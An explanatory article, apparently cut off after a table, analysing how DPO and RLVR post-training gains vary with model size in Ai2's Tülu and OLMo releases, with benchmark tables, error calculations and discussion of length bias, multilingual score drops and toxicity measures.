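# How the effects of DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards vary with model size in Ai2's Tülu and OLMo models

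## The models, the training stages and the scores

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a non-profit research institute in Seattle that builds language models and publishes most of what went into making them. Its Tülu models are chat models built on Meta's base models, while its OLMo models are trained from scratch by Ai2. A base model has only learned to continue text. Post-training then turns it into a system that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are two post-training methods. Ai2 has applied both to models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Few other public releases let outsiders check how the effects of these methods differ between small and large models.

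Ai2 releases a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, after each stage of post-training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists separate downloads for the model after supervised finetuning, after DPO and after RLVR, at each of three sizes, along with the training data. Anyone with enough hardware can therefore run the same test on two consecutive checkpoints and see what the stage between them changed. Developers who share weights usually release only the base model and the finished chat model, and comparing those two shows only the combined effect of all the post-training stages. According to *Tülu 3*, as of November 2024 none of the top fifty models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, had publicly available post-training data.

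### Four size series

A size series is a set of models in several sizes that a developer releases together and trains with nominally the same recipe. The recipe covers the data, the algorithm, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the choice of which checkpoint to keep. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes Tülu 2, the oldest of the four series covered here. Tülu 3 followed a year later. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describe the other two series, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, which Ai2 builds from scratch.

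| Series | Date | Sizes | Base models | Post-training stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | Llama 2 (Meta) | SFT, DPO |
| Tülu 3 | 2024; 405B later | 8B, 70B, 405B | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 2 | November 2024 (7B, 13B); March 2025 (32B); 2025 (1B) | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | OLMo 2 (Ai2) | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 | October 2025 (7B); November 2025 (32B) | 7B, 32B | Olmo 3 (Ai2) | SFT, DPO, RLVR |

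B stands for billions of parameters and SFT for supervised finetuning. The months in the OLMo rows come from the names of the base models. Olmo 3 has two main lines, each with all three stages. The Think models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. The 32B Instruct model is version 3.1 and came out after the others.

"Nominally" matters in that definition because the larger OLMo 2 models also had more training text. Walsh and colleagues trained the 7B base model on 4.05 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the 13B on 5.6 trillion and the 32B on 6.6 trillion, whereas Meta trained each Llama 2 model on 2 trillion. Differences between the 7B and 32B OLMo 2 models may therefore reflect the amount of training text as well as model size.

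Ai2's own base models do have the advantage that their training data is public. Meta does not publish Llama's pretraining data, so nobody outside the company can tell how many problems resembling those in a given maths test Llama was trained on. For the last part of OLMo 2's base-model training, Walsh and colleagues drew on a collection that includes 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics, among them the training questions of GSM8K, one of the tests described below. Knowing what the base model was trained on is useful because a stage of post-training can only add what the base model lacks.

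### What each stage does

Supervised finetuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Given a prompt *x* and an example answer *y*, training lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for the next token and the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. In words: make each token of the example more likely, given everything before it. Tülu 2 used 326,154 such examples. Tülu 3 used 939,344 prompts, with answers that came from people or from strong models, and GPT-4o wrote many of the new ones.

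The recipe already varies with size at the SFT stage. Lambert and colleagues trained their 8B and 70B models for two passes over the same data, but with different learning rates, chosen after a search: 5 × 10⁻⁶ at 8B and 2 × 10⁻⁶ at 70B. Using different rates for different sizes is ordinary practice, and a single rate would probably have handicapped one of the two models. The difference is larger in OLMo 2, where the 7B and 13B models share one SFT dataset, while the 1B and 32B models were trained on a later version from which Ai2 had filtered doubtful maths answers and some other unwanted examples.

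DPO starts from the SFT checkpoint and uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred ($y_c$, for chosen) and one rejected ($y_r$). In Ai2's later series the preferences mostly come from a language model that acts as judge. Older methods first trained a separate reward model on such pairs and then used reinforcement learning to raise its score. DPO skips the reward model and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

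where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood when DPO began. Each fraction therefore measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since then. An answer earns no credit for having been likely all along; what counts is that the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one.

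The smaller the constant β, the further the model can move from its reference before the training signal from a pair of answers weakens. At the start both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and σ gives 0.5. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the relative shift is 4 to 1. With β = 1, this raises σ to 0.8, and the signal from this pair is already weaker. With β = 0.1, σ rises only to about 0.53, and reaching 0.8 would take a relative shift of roughly a million to one. In an answer of several hundred tokens, small changes per token can produce a shift that large because they multiply. Tülu 3 uses a variant of DPO that normalises for the length of the answers.

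In RLVR, the model answers prompts such as maths problems, and a program checks each answer and rewards it only if it is correct. A reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO or GRPO, depending on the release) then makes rewarded answers more likely, while a penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

### The scores

Five benchmarks carry most of the comparison. The settings below are those of Tülu 3, which OLMo 2 took over.

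MATH consists of competition problems in algebra, calculus and other branches of mathematics. The prompt contains four worked examples, and the score is the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over the branches. The final answer can be hard to find in a page of working, so Ai2's scoring program looks for it in three ways. Lambert and colleagues found that this could raise a score by up to 10 points over the strictest of the three, so a low score under strict marking can be partly due to formatting. A training stage that teaches a model to format its answers properly could therefore look like a gain in mathematical ability.

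GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, all arithmetic word problems at primary school level. The prompt shows eight worked examples, and the scoring program takes the last number in the model's reply as the answer.

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as to write exactly three paragraphs. A prompt passes only if the reply follows every such instruction in it, and the score is the percentage of prompts that pass under the looser of the benchmark's two marking schemes.

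AlpacaEval has no correct answers, so a judge model compares the tested model's reply with a reference reply to the same prompt. The score is the win rate, the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins. Ivison and colleagues used the first version, with a 2023 edition of GPT-4 as judge. The later releases report version 2, which takes its reference replies from GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for the advantage that longer replies get from their length. The two versions are on different scales, so only differences within one version are meaningful. The 70B Tülu 2 model scores 95.1 on the first version after DPO, while the finished 70B Tülu 3 model scores 49.8 on the second, although Tülu 3 is the better model by almost any other measure.

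Ai2's safety average is a model's mean score on six tests of whether it refuses harmful requests. Some of the tests also measure whether it answers harmless ones. Higher scores are better.

All these scores come from Lambert and colleagues' "development suite", the tests they consulted while choosing data and settings. RLVR's training prompts are especially close to these tests, since they come from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K and from instructions like those in IFEval. A gain on these benchmarks shows that a stage improved the skills Ai2 was targeting, but not necessarily the model's general ability.

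### Stage gains

A stage gain is the score after a training stage minus the score before it, at one model size. Write $S_{\text{before}}(N)$ and $S_{\text{after}}(N)$ for the two scores of a model with *N* parameters. The stage gain is then

$$G(N) = S_{\text{after}}(N) - S_{\text{before}}(N),$$

and whether the stage does more for large models is a question about $G(N_{\text{large}}) - G(N_{\text{small}})$, a difference of differences. It takes four scores to answer. Final scores supply two of them.

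Tülu 3's results on MATH show how far apart the two questions can be. The finished 70B model scores 63.0 and the finished 8B model 43.7, a gap of 19.3 points. It would be easy to conclude that Ai2's post-training works better on the larger model. But the gap was already there after supervised finetuning, and it was wider:

| MATH score | 8B | 70B | 70B minus 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 31.5 | 53.7 | 22.2 |
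| DPO stage gain | +10.5 | +8.6 | −1.9 |
| RLVR stage gain | +1.7 | +0.7 | −1.0 |
| Final | 43.7 | 63.0 | 19.3 |

DPO and RLVR both added fewer points at 70B than at 8B, which slightly narrowed the larger model's lead. Most of that lead comes from the base model and the SFT stage.

Gains can be measured in points or as the share of remaining errors removed, and the choice can reverse which model appears to benefit more. After SFT, the 8B model still got 68.5% of the problems wrong, and DPO removed about 15% of those errors. The 70B model got 46.3% wrong, and DPO removed about 19% of those. So the 8B model gained more points, but DPO removed a larger share of the 70B model's errors. Neither unit is the right one in general. Ai2 publishes points, which are easy to add up, but a strong model has fewer points left to gain, and near the top of a scale a small gain may reflect the test more than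 the training.

Stage gains are less affected than final scores by test settings, which sometimes differ between model sizes. The results for the 405B Tülu 3 model list different numbers of worked examples for MMLU, PopQA and BigBenchHard than the 8B and 70B results do, so comparing final scores on these benchmarks mixes the effect of size with that of test format. A stage gain compares two checkpoints tested in the same format, which removes much of this problem, if not all of it.

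### How large a difference has to be

Every benchmark is a sample of the questions someone might have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. For a proportion *p* of correct answers on *n* independent questions, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 60% on 5,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5,000) = 0.0069, or about 0.7 points. A score of 85% on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K has a standard error of about 1 point. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

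Subtracting one score from another increases the error. If two scores are independent and each has an error of 0.7 points, their difference has an error of 0.7 × √2, or about 1 point. The difference between two stage gains involves four scores, so its error is about 1.4 points. On a test of 5,000 questions, then, chance alone could explain why DPO's gain on MATH was 1.9 points smaller at 70B.

This is too pessimistic, because the checkpoints before and after a stage answer the same questions. Most questions are easy for both or too hard for both, and these add no noise to the comparison. What matters is the share that switches from wrong to right, *b*, and the share that switches from right to wrong, *c*. The gain is *b* − *c*, and its standard error is

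$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If a model goes from 60% to 65% on 5,000 questions, with 8% of the questions switching to right and 3% to wrong, the paired error is just under 0.5 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give an error of nearly 1 point. Readers can't work out *b* and *c* from the percentages in Ai2's tables, but they can recover them because the checkpoints are public and Ai2's evaluation software stores the result for each question.

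Neither formula accounts for random variation between training runs. Lambert and colleagues repeated their SFT stage with different random seeds, which change the order of the examples, among other things. Five 8B runs averaged between 59.8 and 60.1 over the whole suite. Three 70B runs averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, a spread of 2.6 points, but three runs are too few to show that larger models vary more. Ai2 started DPO from the best run at each size, so a lucky SFT score may make the DPO gain look smaller than it would on average, especially at 70B, where the runs differed more.

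## Tülu 2: the same DPO recipe at 7B, 13B and 70B

Ai2 released Tülu 2 in November 2023. It remains the cleanest size comparison of DPO among the Tülu releases, because Ai2 trained all three models on the same preference pairs with the same DPO settings. At the time, nobody outside the large companies knew whether DPO would work on large models. The method was six months old, and Zephyr-Beta, the model that had made it popular, had 7 billion parameters. Ivison and colleagues present their 70B model as the first stable demonstration of DPO at that scale.

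### The design

Ivison and colleagues at Ai2 first finetuned the three Llama 2 base models for two passes on the same SFT mix. They then ran DPO on a filtered version of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with answers that GPT-4 had ranked. The filtered version had one pair of answers per prompt. The answers came from other models, so all three sizes trained on the same text.

The paper's appendix lists one set of DPO settings for all three sizes: a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, β = 0.1, batches of 32 pairs and three passes over the data, or roughly 6,000 updates. The only listed difference is hardware, with 512 chips for the 70B run and 256 for the others. The SFT stage differed slightly in its learning rate, which was 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the two smaller models and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for the 70B, so DPO did not start from strictly matched checkpoints.

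Tülu 2 took its DPO settings from Zephyr-Beta, whose developers had chosen them for a 7B model. Nathan Lambert of the Tülu 2 team recalls in *RLHF progress*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, that the first 70B run with these settings worked and that the team had time for only one. During that run, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by about 5 points in the first pass over the data, by another 4 in the second and only marginally in the third, so the 70B model had gained most of what it could from this recipe on that test. It might have gained more from a recipe tuned for 70B, and a single run can't show how much of the result was luck.

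### Stage gains

The table shows what DPO added at each size. Except on ToxiGen, higher scores are better.

| DPO stage gain | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (win rate, version 1) | +11.2 | +10.6 | +8.5 |
| MT-Bench (scale of 1 to 10) | −0.03 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | +0.5 | +3.5 | −1.5 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | −3.0 | −0.1 | −2.4 |
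| Codex-Eval (programming) | +3.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| TydiQA (multilingual) | −1.9 | −13.5 | −17.8 |
| ToxiGen (% toxic outputs) | −6.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Average without MT-Bench | +1.6 | +0.1 | −1.7 |

The bottom row suggests that DPO helps a small model and harms a large one. That would be a poor summary. Most of the decline comes from TydiQA, and without it the average gains are +3.1, +2.4 and +1.0. About two thirds of the decline that remains comes from AlpacaEval and ToxiGen, where the 70B model had little room to improve. (The published 7B average also contains an error somewhere. The seven scores after DPO average 57.1, while the paper has 56.3, so the first gain in the row may really be +2.4.)

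DPO changed the mean score on the four tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming only slightly, by +0.2 points at 7B, +0.8 at 13B and −0.8 at 70B. Some of the individual changes amount to only a few questions. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), the paper on the first Tülu models, Wang, Ivison and colleagues tested models on 200 random GSM8K questions to save time. Tülu 2 reuses their evaluation framework, and its GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, as they would be with 200 questions. If Tülu 2 also used 200 questions, the 13B model's gain of 3.5 points is seven questions, and the 70B model's loss of 1.5 points is three. With 200 questions, a single score of 70% has a standard error of more than 3 points.

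Ai2 later repeated the recipe on newer Meta models at 8B and 70B, which offers a rough check. On the same four tests, the scores in Ai2's *Model Card for Llama 3 Tulu V2+DPO 8B* imply a mean DPO gain of about 1 point at both sizes. Those in Ai2's *Model Card for Llama 3.1 Tulu V2+DPO 70B* give gains of 0.4 points at 8B and 2.8 at 70B. The larger model therefore gained less in the original Tülu 2 family, about the same with Llama 3 and more with Llama 3.1, so there is no consistent size trend. Ivison and colleagues' conclusion that DPO leaves most capabilities roughly unchanged looks right.

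### AlpacaEval in points and in log-odds

DPO improved scores most on AlpacaEval, and the gain in points shrank as model size increased. But the 70B model already won 86.6% of its comparisons before DPO, so a ceiling effect limited its possible gain to 13.4 points, compared with 26.1 for the 7B model.

Log-odds remove the bound. A win rate *p* corresponds to odds of *p* to 1 − *p*, and the stage gain in log-odds is

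$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}.$$

For the 7B model this is ln(85.1/14.9) − ln(73.9/26.1) = 1.74 − 1.04 = 0.70. The same calculation for the other two gives a rising series:

| AlpacaEval | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate before and after DPO | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| Gain in points | 11.2 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
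| Gain in log-odds | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| Factor by which the odds rose | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Share of losses removed | 43% | 50% | 63% |

DPO doubled the 7B model's odds of winning and tripled the 70B model's. If the 70B model's log-odds had risen by only 0.70, as the 7B model's did, its win rate after DPO would have been 92.9% instead of 95.1%. So whether DPO's gain grows or shrinks with model size depends on whether it is measured in log-odds or percentage points, as was also true of DPO's gains on MATH in Tülu 3.

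Log-odds are arguably the better measure here. DPO assumes that every answer has a strength, and that the probability of one answer beating another is the logistic function of the difference between their strengths. If whole language models behave in roughly the same way, a change in log-odds against a fixed opponent is a change in strength. Every model here did face a fixed opponent, the same set of answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Percentage points, however, measure something users would notice. The judge prefers the 7B model's answer in an additional 11.2% of cases after DPO, and that may be the number that matters to someone deciding which model to improve.

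When scores are near 100%, a few judgments can also change the log-odds a lot. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and after DPO the 70B model lost on only about 39 of them. Ten more losses would have reduced its log-odds gain from 1.10 to 0.86, close to the 13B model's. The 7B and 70B gains differ by 2.7 points, or 0.40 in log-odds, with standard errors of 2.4 and 0.23 if all the scores are treated as independent. Pairing the answers prompt by prompt would shrink both errors, but based on the published percentages, neither difference reaches two standard errors.

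In MT-Bench, GPT-4 gives each reply a mark from 1 to 10 rather than comparing it with a reference answer, over 80 questions with one follow-up each. DPO barely changed the 7B model's score (6.30 to 6.27; Ai2's *Model Card for Tulu V2 DPO 70B* gives 6.29 for the second figure), while the 13B rose from 6.70 to 7.00 and the 70B from 7.49 to 7.89. This pattern appears to give the log-odds trend independent but fragile support, because nearly half of the 70B model's gain comes from one of the eight question categories, reasoning, where its mark rose from 5.50 to 7.00. Without that category, the changes are −0.03, +0.37 and +0.24, so the 13B model gains most. At 7B, a fall of almost a full mark in mathematics cancelled out small gains in writing, role-play and science. The 13B model also lost 0.8 in mathematics but gained more than a mark in both writing and role-play. The 70B model's mathematics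 mark hardly changed.

Another problem with both tests is that GPT-4 judged the results and had also ranked the answers in UltraFeedback. Lambert's Interconnects post calls this possible contamination that is hard to measure. A model can gain on AlpacaEval by becoming more helpful or by learning which answers GPT-4 rates highly, and a larger model may well be better at both.

### Longer answers

One of those tastes is length. Ivison and colleagues report the mean length of the answers to the AlpacaEval prompts:

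| Mean answer length | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 1,248 | 1,034 | 1,011 |
| After DPO | 1,437 | 1,414 | 1,414 |
| Growth | 189 (15%) | 380 (37%) | 403 (40%) |

They give no unit, but it is probably characters, which the AlpacaEval software counts. An answer of 1,414 characters is roughly 300 tokens of English.

DPO lengthened answers more than twice as much at 70B as at 7B, but the 70B model's answers did not end up longer than the 7B model's. The larger models started with shorter answers, and after DPO all three means are within 23 characters of one another. The simplest explanation is that every model learned about the same length from the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, so the model that started furthest from that length changed the most. If so, the growth depends as much on the SFT checkpoint as on DPO, and a reader who saw only the bottom row could wrongly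 conclude that DPO makes large models verbose.

The means for the 13B and 70B models agree to the last digit, which may be coincidence or a copying error. A few failed answers may partly explain the 7B SFT model's high mean length. Models could write up to 8,192 tokens, so a single answer that repeated itself until the limit would add about 40 characters to the mean over 805 answers. Medians computed from the released checkpoints would show whether such failures raised the mean.

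Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, the test's official ranking, carries a caution that GPT-4, the judge, may favour longer outputs. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), the original test randomised the order in which the judge saw the two answers but did not correct for length or style, because human raters had shown similar biases. Across 13B models that they had finetuned on different datasets, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the win rate and the mean number of distinct tokens in an answer, a measure related to length. The verdicts of a dummy judge that always picks the answer with more distinct tokens explained 91% of the variation in GPT-4's win rates.

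The bias can outweigh a ninefold difference in size. In the same paper, a 7B model trained on data that included long answers from GPT models reached a win rate of 48.6, while a 65B model trained only on human-written data reached 43.4. Human raters, however, found the 65B model's answers acceptable more often. These correlations don't prove that padding alone raises win rates, because the models had different training data, and good data may produce answers that are both longer and better. But the correlations still make it hard to trust a win rate that is not corrected for length when answers grow by 40%.

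For Tülu 2 this matters because response length grew most at 70B. If GPT-4's ratings favoured longer responses, the 70B model benefited more than the 7B, and the rise in log-odds gains with model size could be an artefact. The Llama 2 results can't rule this out, but the later runs can help because Ai2 reports both versions of AlpacaEval for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Their DPO stage used the same data, learning rate, batch size and number of passes.

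| DPO stage gain | Llama 3, 8B | Llama 3, 70B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Llama 3.1, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, points | +13.6 | +10.6 | +12.9 | +10.9 |
| Version 1, log-odds | 1.24 | 1.55 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Version 2 with length correction, points | +3.8 | +9.8 | +5.7 | +11.6 |
| Version 2 with length correction, log-odds | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

Version 1 repeats the Llama 2 pattern in both families: as model size increases, the gain from DPO shrinks in points but grows in log-odds. On the corrected version, the 70B model gains more in both units, even after the correction for length. Even the 70B models win less than 30% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo, so a ceiling doesn't limit their gains. This is the best evidence that the ceiling caused the shrinking gain in points on version 1, and that this DPO recipe improved the answers, as judged by GPT-4, more at 70B than at 7B or 8B.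 The evidence is limited to two related families of base models, with one DPO model at each size.

### The fall on TydiQA

TydiQA has questions in 11 languages, each with a passage that contains the answer. DPO lowered scores more the larger the model was, which reversed the ranking. After SFT the scores were 46.4, 53.2 and 53.6 from the smallest model to the largest, and after DPO they were 44.5, 39.7 and 35.8. The losses were larger for Llama 3 and also grew with model size, from 35.1 points at 8B to 46.4 at 70B.

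Ivison and colleagues point out that the SFT mix and UltraFeedback are both mostly in English, and that neither deliberately includes multilingual data. They think DPO moved the models further from the multilingual text that the test requires, and that adding such text to both stages might help. This is plausible, but it does not explain why the 7B model lost so little.

The scoring is another possible explanation. TydiQA uses F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and a short reference answer, and penalises extra words. If the reference is two words long, a model that replies with exactly those words scores 100, while one that puts them in a twelve-word sentence scores 29, because only a sixth of its words match. If DPO taught the models to answer in sentences, scores would fall without any loss of language ability. Scores also fell more where answers grew more,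 by 1.9 points where answers grew by 15%, 13.5 where they grew by 37% and 17.8 where they grew by 40%. This is only weak evidence, because there are just three models and the lengths come from a different test. Reading a few dozen TydiQA answers from each checkpoint would probably show which of the two explanations is right.

It would be useful to know which explanation is right, because they lead to quite different conclusions. One is that DPO makes large models forget languages, and the other is that it makes them give long answers on a test where the correct answer is only a couple of words.

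### Toxic outputs and the two SFT mixes

ToxiGen uses prompts that try to draw out hateful statements about 14 groups of people, with 500 prompts per group. A classifier then labels each output as toxic or not. Ivison and colleagues tested the Llama 2 base models, models finetuned on the SFT mix of the first Tülu release (V1), models finetuned on the new mix (V2), and the V2 models after DPO:

| Toxic outputs (%) | 7B | 13B | 70B |
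|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.3 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| SFT on the V1 mix | 39.9 | 18.7 | 0.0 |
| SFT on the V2 mix | 7.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| SFT on the V2 mix, then DPO | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

DPO reduced the share of toxic outputs by 6.5 percentage points at 7B and 0.3 at 70B, but only 0.5% of the 70B model's outputs were toxic before DPO. This is a floor effect, the opposite of the ceiling effect on AlpacaEval. The relative reduction was 93% at 7B, 35% at 13B and 60% at 70B, so it doesn't follow a steady trend with size either. At 70B, DPO reduced toxic outputs from about 35 to 14 out of 7,000, and these counts are too low to show whether DPO makes large models safer.

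A score near zero isn't necessarily good, either, because a model that refuses every prompt about a minority group also produces no toxic text. Wang and colleagues suspected that their larger models had overlearned refusals, and Lambert, in Interconnects, considers a ToxiGen score below 0.5 almost certainly a sign of too much filtering. XSTest, which measures both how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it follows unsafe ones, is more informative because its scores are well above zero. In the Llama 3.1 runs, DPO reduced the share of harmless prompts that the model refused from 11.2% to 8.4% at 8B and from 13.6% to 9.2% at 70B. The share of unsafe prompts that it followed rose from 13.0% to 15.5% at 8B and fell from 15.5% to 14.0% at 70B. Each of these changes amounts to a few prompts. Ai2 also notes that the preference stage did not train the models to give safe answers,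 so large effects would have been surprising.

The training data affected the apparent size trend much more. Larger models look much safer with the V1 mix, where the 7B model produced toxic text in 39.9% of cases and the 70B model in none. With the V2 mix, models trained from the same two base models differ by 6.5 points. After DPO, they differ by 0.3 points, and the 13B model produces toxic text most often of the three.

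The two mixes share many sources. For V2, Ivison and colleagues cut back FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks, and dropped Dolly, a set of human-written instructions. They added several newer datasets, including 30,000 answers by GPT-4 from Open-Orca. Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest why these changes could matter. When they finetuned the original 13B LLaMA on one dataset at a time, the share of toxic outputs was 78.9% with Dolly and 61.4% with FLAN, but 2.5% with ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, and 1.2% with answers by GPT-4. Models appear to learn to refuse by imitating chatbots that refuse. Perhaps the 70B model learned to refuse from the V1 mix, where such examples made up a smaller share of the data, while the 7B needed a larger share.

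Even the V1 trend does not hold for other base models. When Wang and colleagues trained the first LLaMA generation on that mix, the shares of toxic outputs were 10.6% at 7B, 0.1% at 13B, 3.0% at 30B and 7.7% at 65B, so the largest model did worse than two smaller ones. The overall figure can also depend on very few topics. At 7B, prompts about Native Americans, one of 14 groups, led to toxic text in 75.6% of cases and account for half of the overall figure.

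Ivison and colleagues found that the V2 mix improved the overall average by 13% at 7B but only 1% at 70B, and suggested that the quality of instruction data may matter less for larger models. In points, the average over eight tests rose by 6.4 at 7B, 4.8 at 13B and 0.9 at 70B. But ToxiGen alone contributed 4.1 of the 6.4 points at 7B, and the 70B model could not improve on that test because the V1 mix had already brought its score to zero, the best possible score. The paper also gives two different TruthfulQA scores for the 7B model. Without these two tests, the V2 mix raised the average by 1.4 points at 7B, 1.8 at 13B and 0.5 at 70B. The 70B model still gained least, but a difference of about one point is weak evidence for a general rule about data quality and model size.

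## Tülu 3: preference tuning at 8B, 70B and 405B

In Tülu 2, all three model sizes used the same preference pairs and DPO settings. For Tülu 3, Ai2 chose the pairs and settings separately for the 8B and 70B models, and later applied a similar recipe to a 405B model. Choosing them separately probably produced better models, but it makes the effect of size harder to isolate. When DPO gains differ between 8B and 70B, the cause may be model size, the preference data or the learning rate.

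### Length-normalised DPO

Tülu 3 uses a variant of DPO that divides each answer's change in log-probability by the answer's length. With |y| for the number of tokens in an answer, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

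The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so in ordinary DPO a long answer can affect the objective more than a short one. If training makes every token 1% more likely, the log-probability rises by about 1 for an answer of 100 tokens and by about 4 for one of 400. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the chosen answer is likely to be the longer one, and the model can then do well on the pair by making all the tokens in long text slightly more likely. Dividing by length makes the change about 0.01 per token for both answers. Lambert and colleagues expected this to reduce length bias, though a model can still learn to favour longer answers if the chosen answers tend to be longer.

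Dividing by length also changes what β means. If both answers have *L* tokens, the formula is the same as ordinary DPO with β divided by *L*. Tülu 3's β of 5 then corresponds to 0.1 for answers of 50 tokens and to 0.017 for answers of 300. Tülu 2 used a β of 0.1, so for answers longer than 50 tokens, Tülu 3 sets a looser limit on how far the model can move, even though its β is fifty times larger.

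Lambert and colleagues chose this variant after comparing four algorithms on an early SFT checkpoint, with UltraFeedback as training data. One of the four, SimPO, is similar to DPO but does not use a reference model.

| Algorithm | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
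| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO improved on the checkpoint, but this is weak evidence for the algorithm itself, because it was run six times and beat the starting score twice, while ordinary DPO was run only once, with the Tülu 2 settings. The number of passes over the data mattered more than the choice between the two. With the same learning rate and β, length-normalised DPO scored 53.4 after three passes and 57.3 after one. In their summary of the project, Lambert and colleagues report roughly similar results across algorithms with better tuning and length normalisation, and say they used DPO because it was simple and efficient. In a later comparison, PPO reached slightly lower averages than DPO and took 28 hours on two servers, while DPO took about 4 hours on one.

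### How Ai2 made the preference pairs

Ai2 extended the UltraFeedback procedure. For each prompt, it drew four models at random from a pool and had each write an answer. The pool contained 22 outside models, from Falcon 7B to GPT-4o. GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. Ai2 used the answer with the highest mean rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower means. This procedure doesn't compare maths answers with a known solution, so GPT-4o can rate a well-written wrong answer above a correct one.

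Some pairs include on-policy data, meaning answers written by the model being trained or by its immediate predecessor. In these pairs, a Tülu 3 SFT model wrote one answer and an outside model wrote the other, so DPO changes the probability of text that the model would produce. Lambert and colleagues found, in an experiment with answers from an early 8B SFT model, that including such pairs gave a better average score than using outside answers alone. The final data has only 19,444 of these pairs, or 7% of the 8B mix and 6% of the 70B mix.

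Ai2 made another set of pairs, Persona IF, for instruction following. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, and an answer to the relaxed prompt became the rejected answer to the original. If the original prompt asks for exactly three paragraphs, for example, the rejected answer might have four.

The choice of judge made little difference. Ai2 trained a model on each of five judges' ratings of the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers, and the models' average scores ranged from 56.6 to 57.3. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a GPT-4 judge, the model trained on Llama 3.1 405B's ratings had a win rate of 21.5%, and the one trained on GPT-4o's ratings 20.6%. Training on GPT-4o's ratings therefore gave no advantage on this test, which eases the worry about contamination that Tülu 2 raised.

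### Gains at three sizes

The table gives the gains from the DPO stage on the nine non-safety tests with scores at all three sizes. Safety scores fell at every size.

| DPO stage gain | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected) | +21.1 | +23.3 | +19.4 |
| MATH | +10.5 | +8.6 | −3.5 |
| GSM8K | +8.1 | +2.4 | +0.6 |
| IFEval | +8.3 | +0.5 | +2.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | +2.8 | +4.4 | +2.2 |
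| PopQA (lesser-known facts) | 0.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | −1.0 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −2.3 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| HumanEval+ (same, stricter checks) | −2.8 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| Average | +5.0 | +4.4 | +2.7 |

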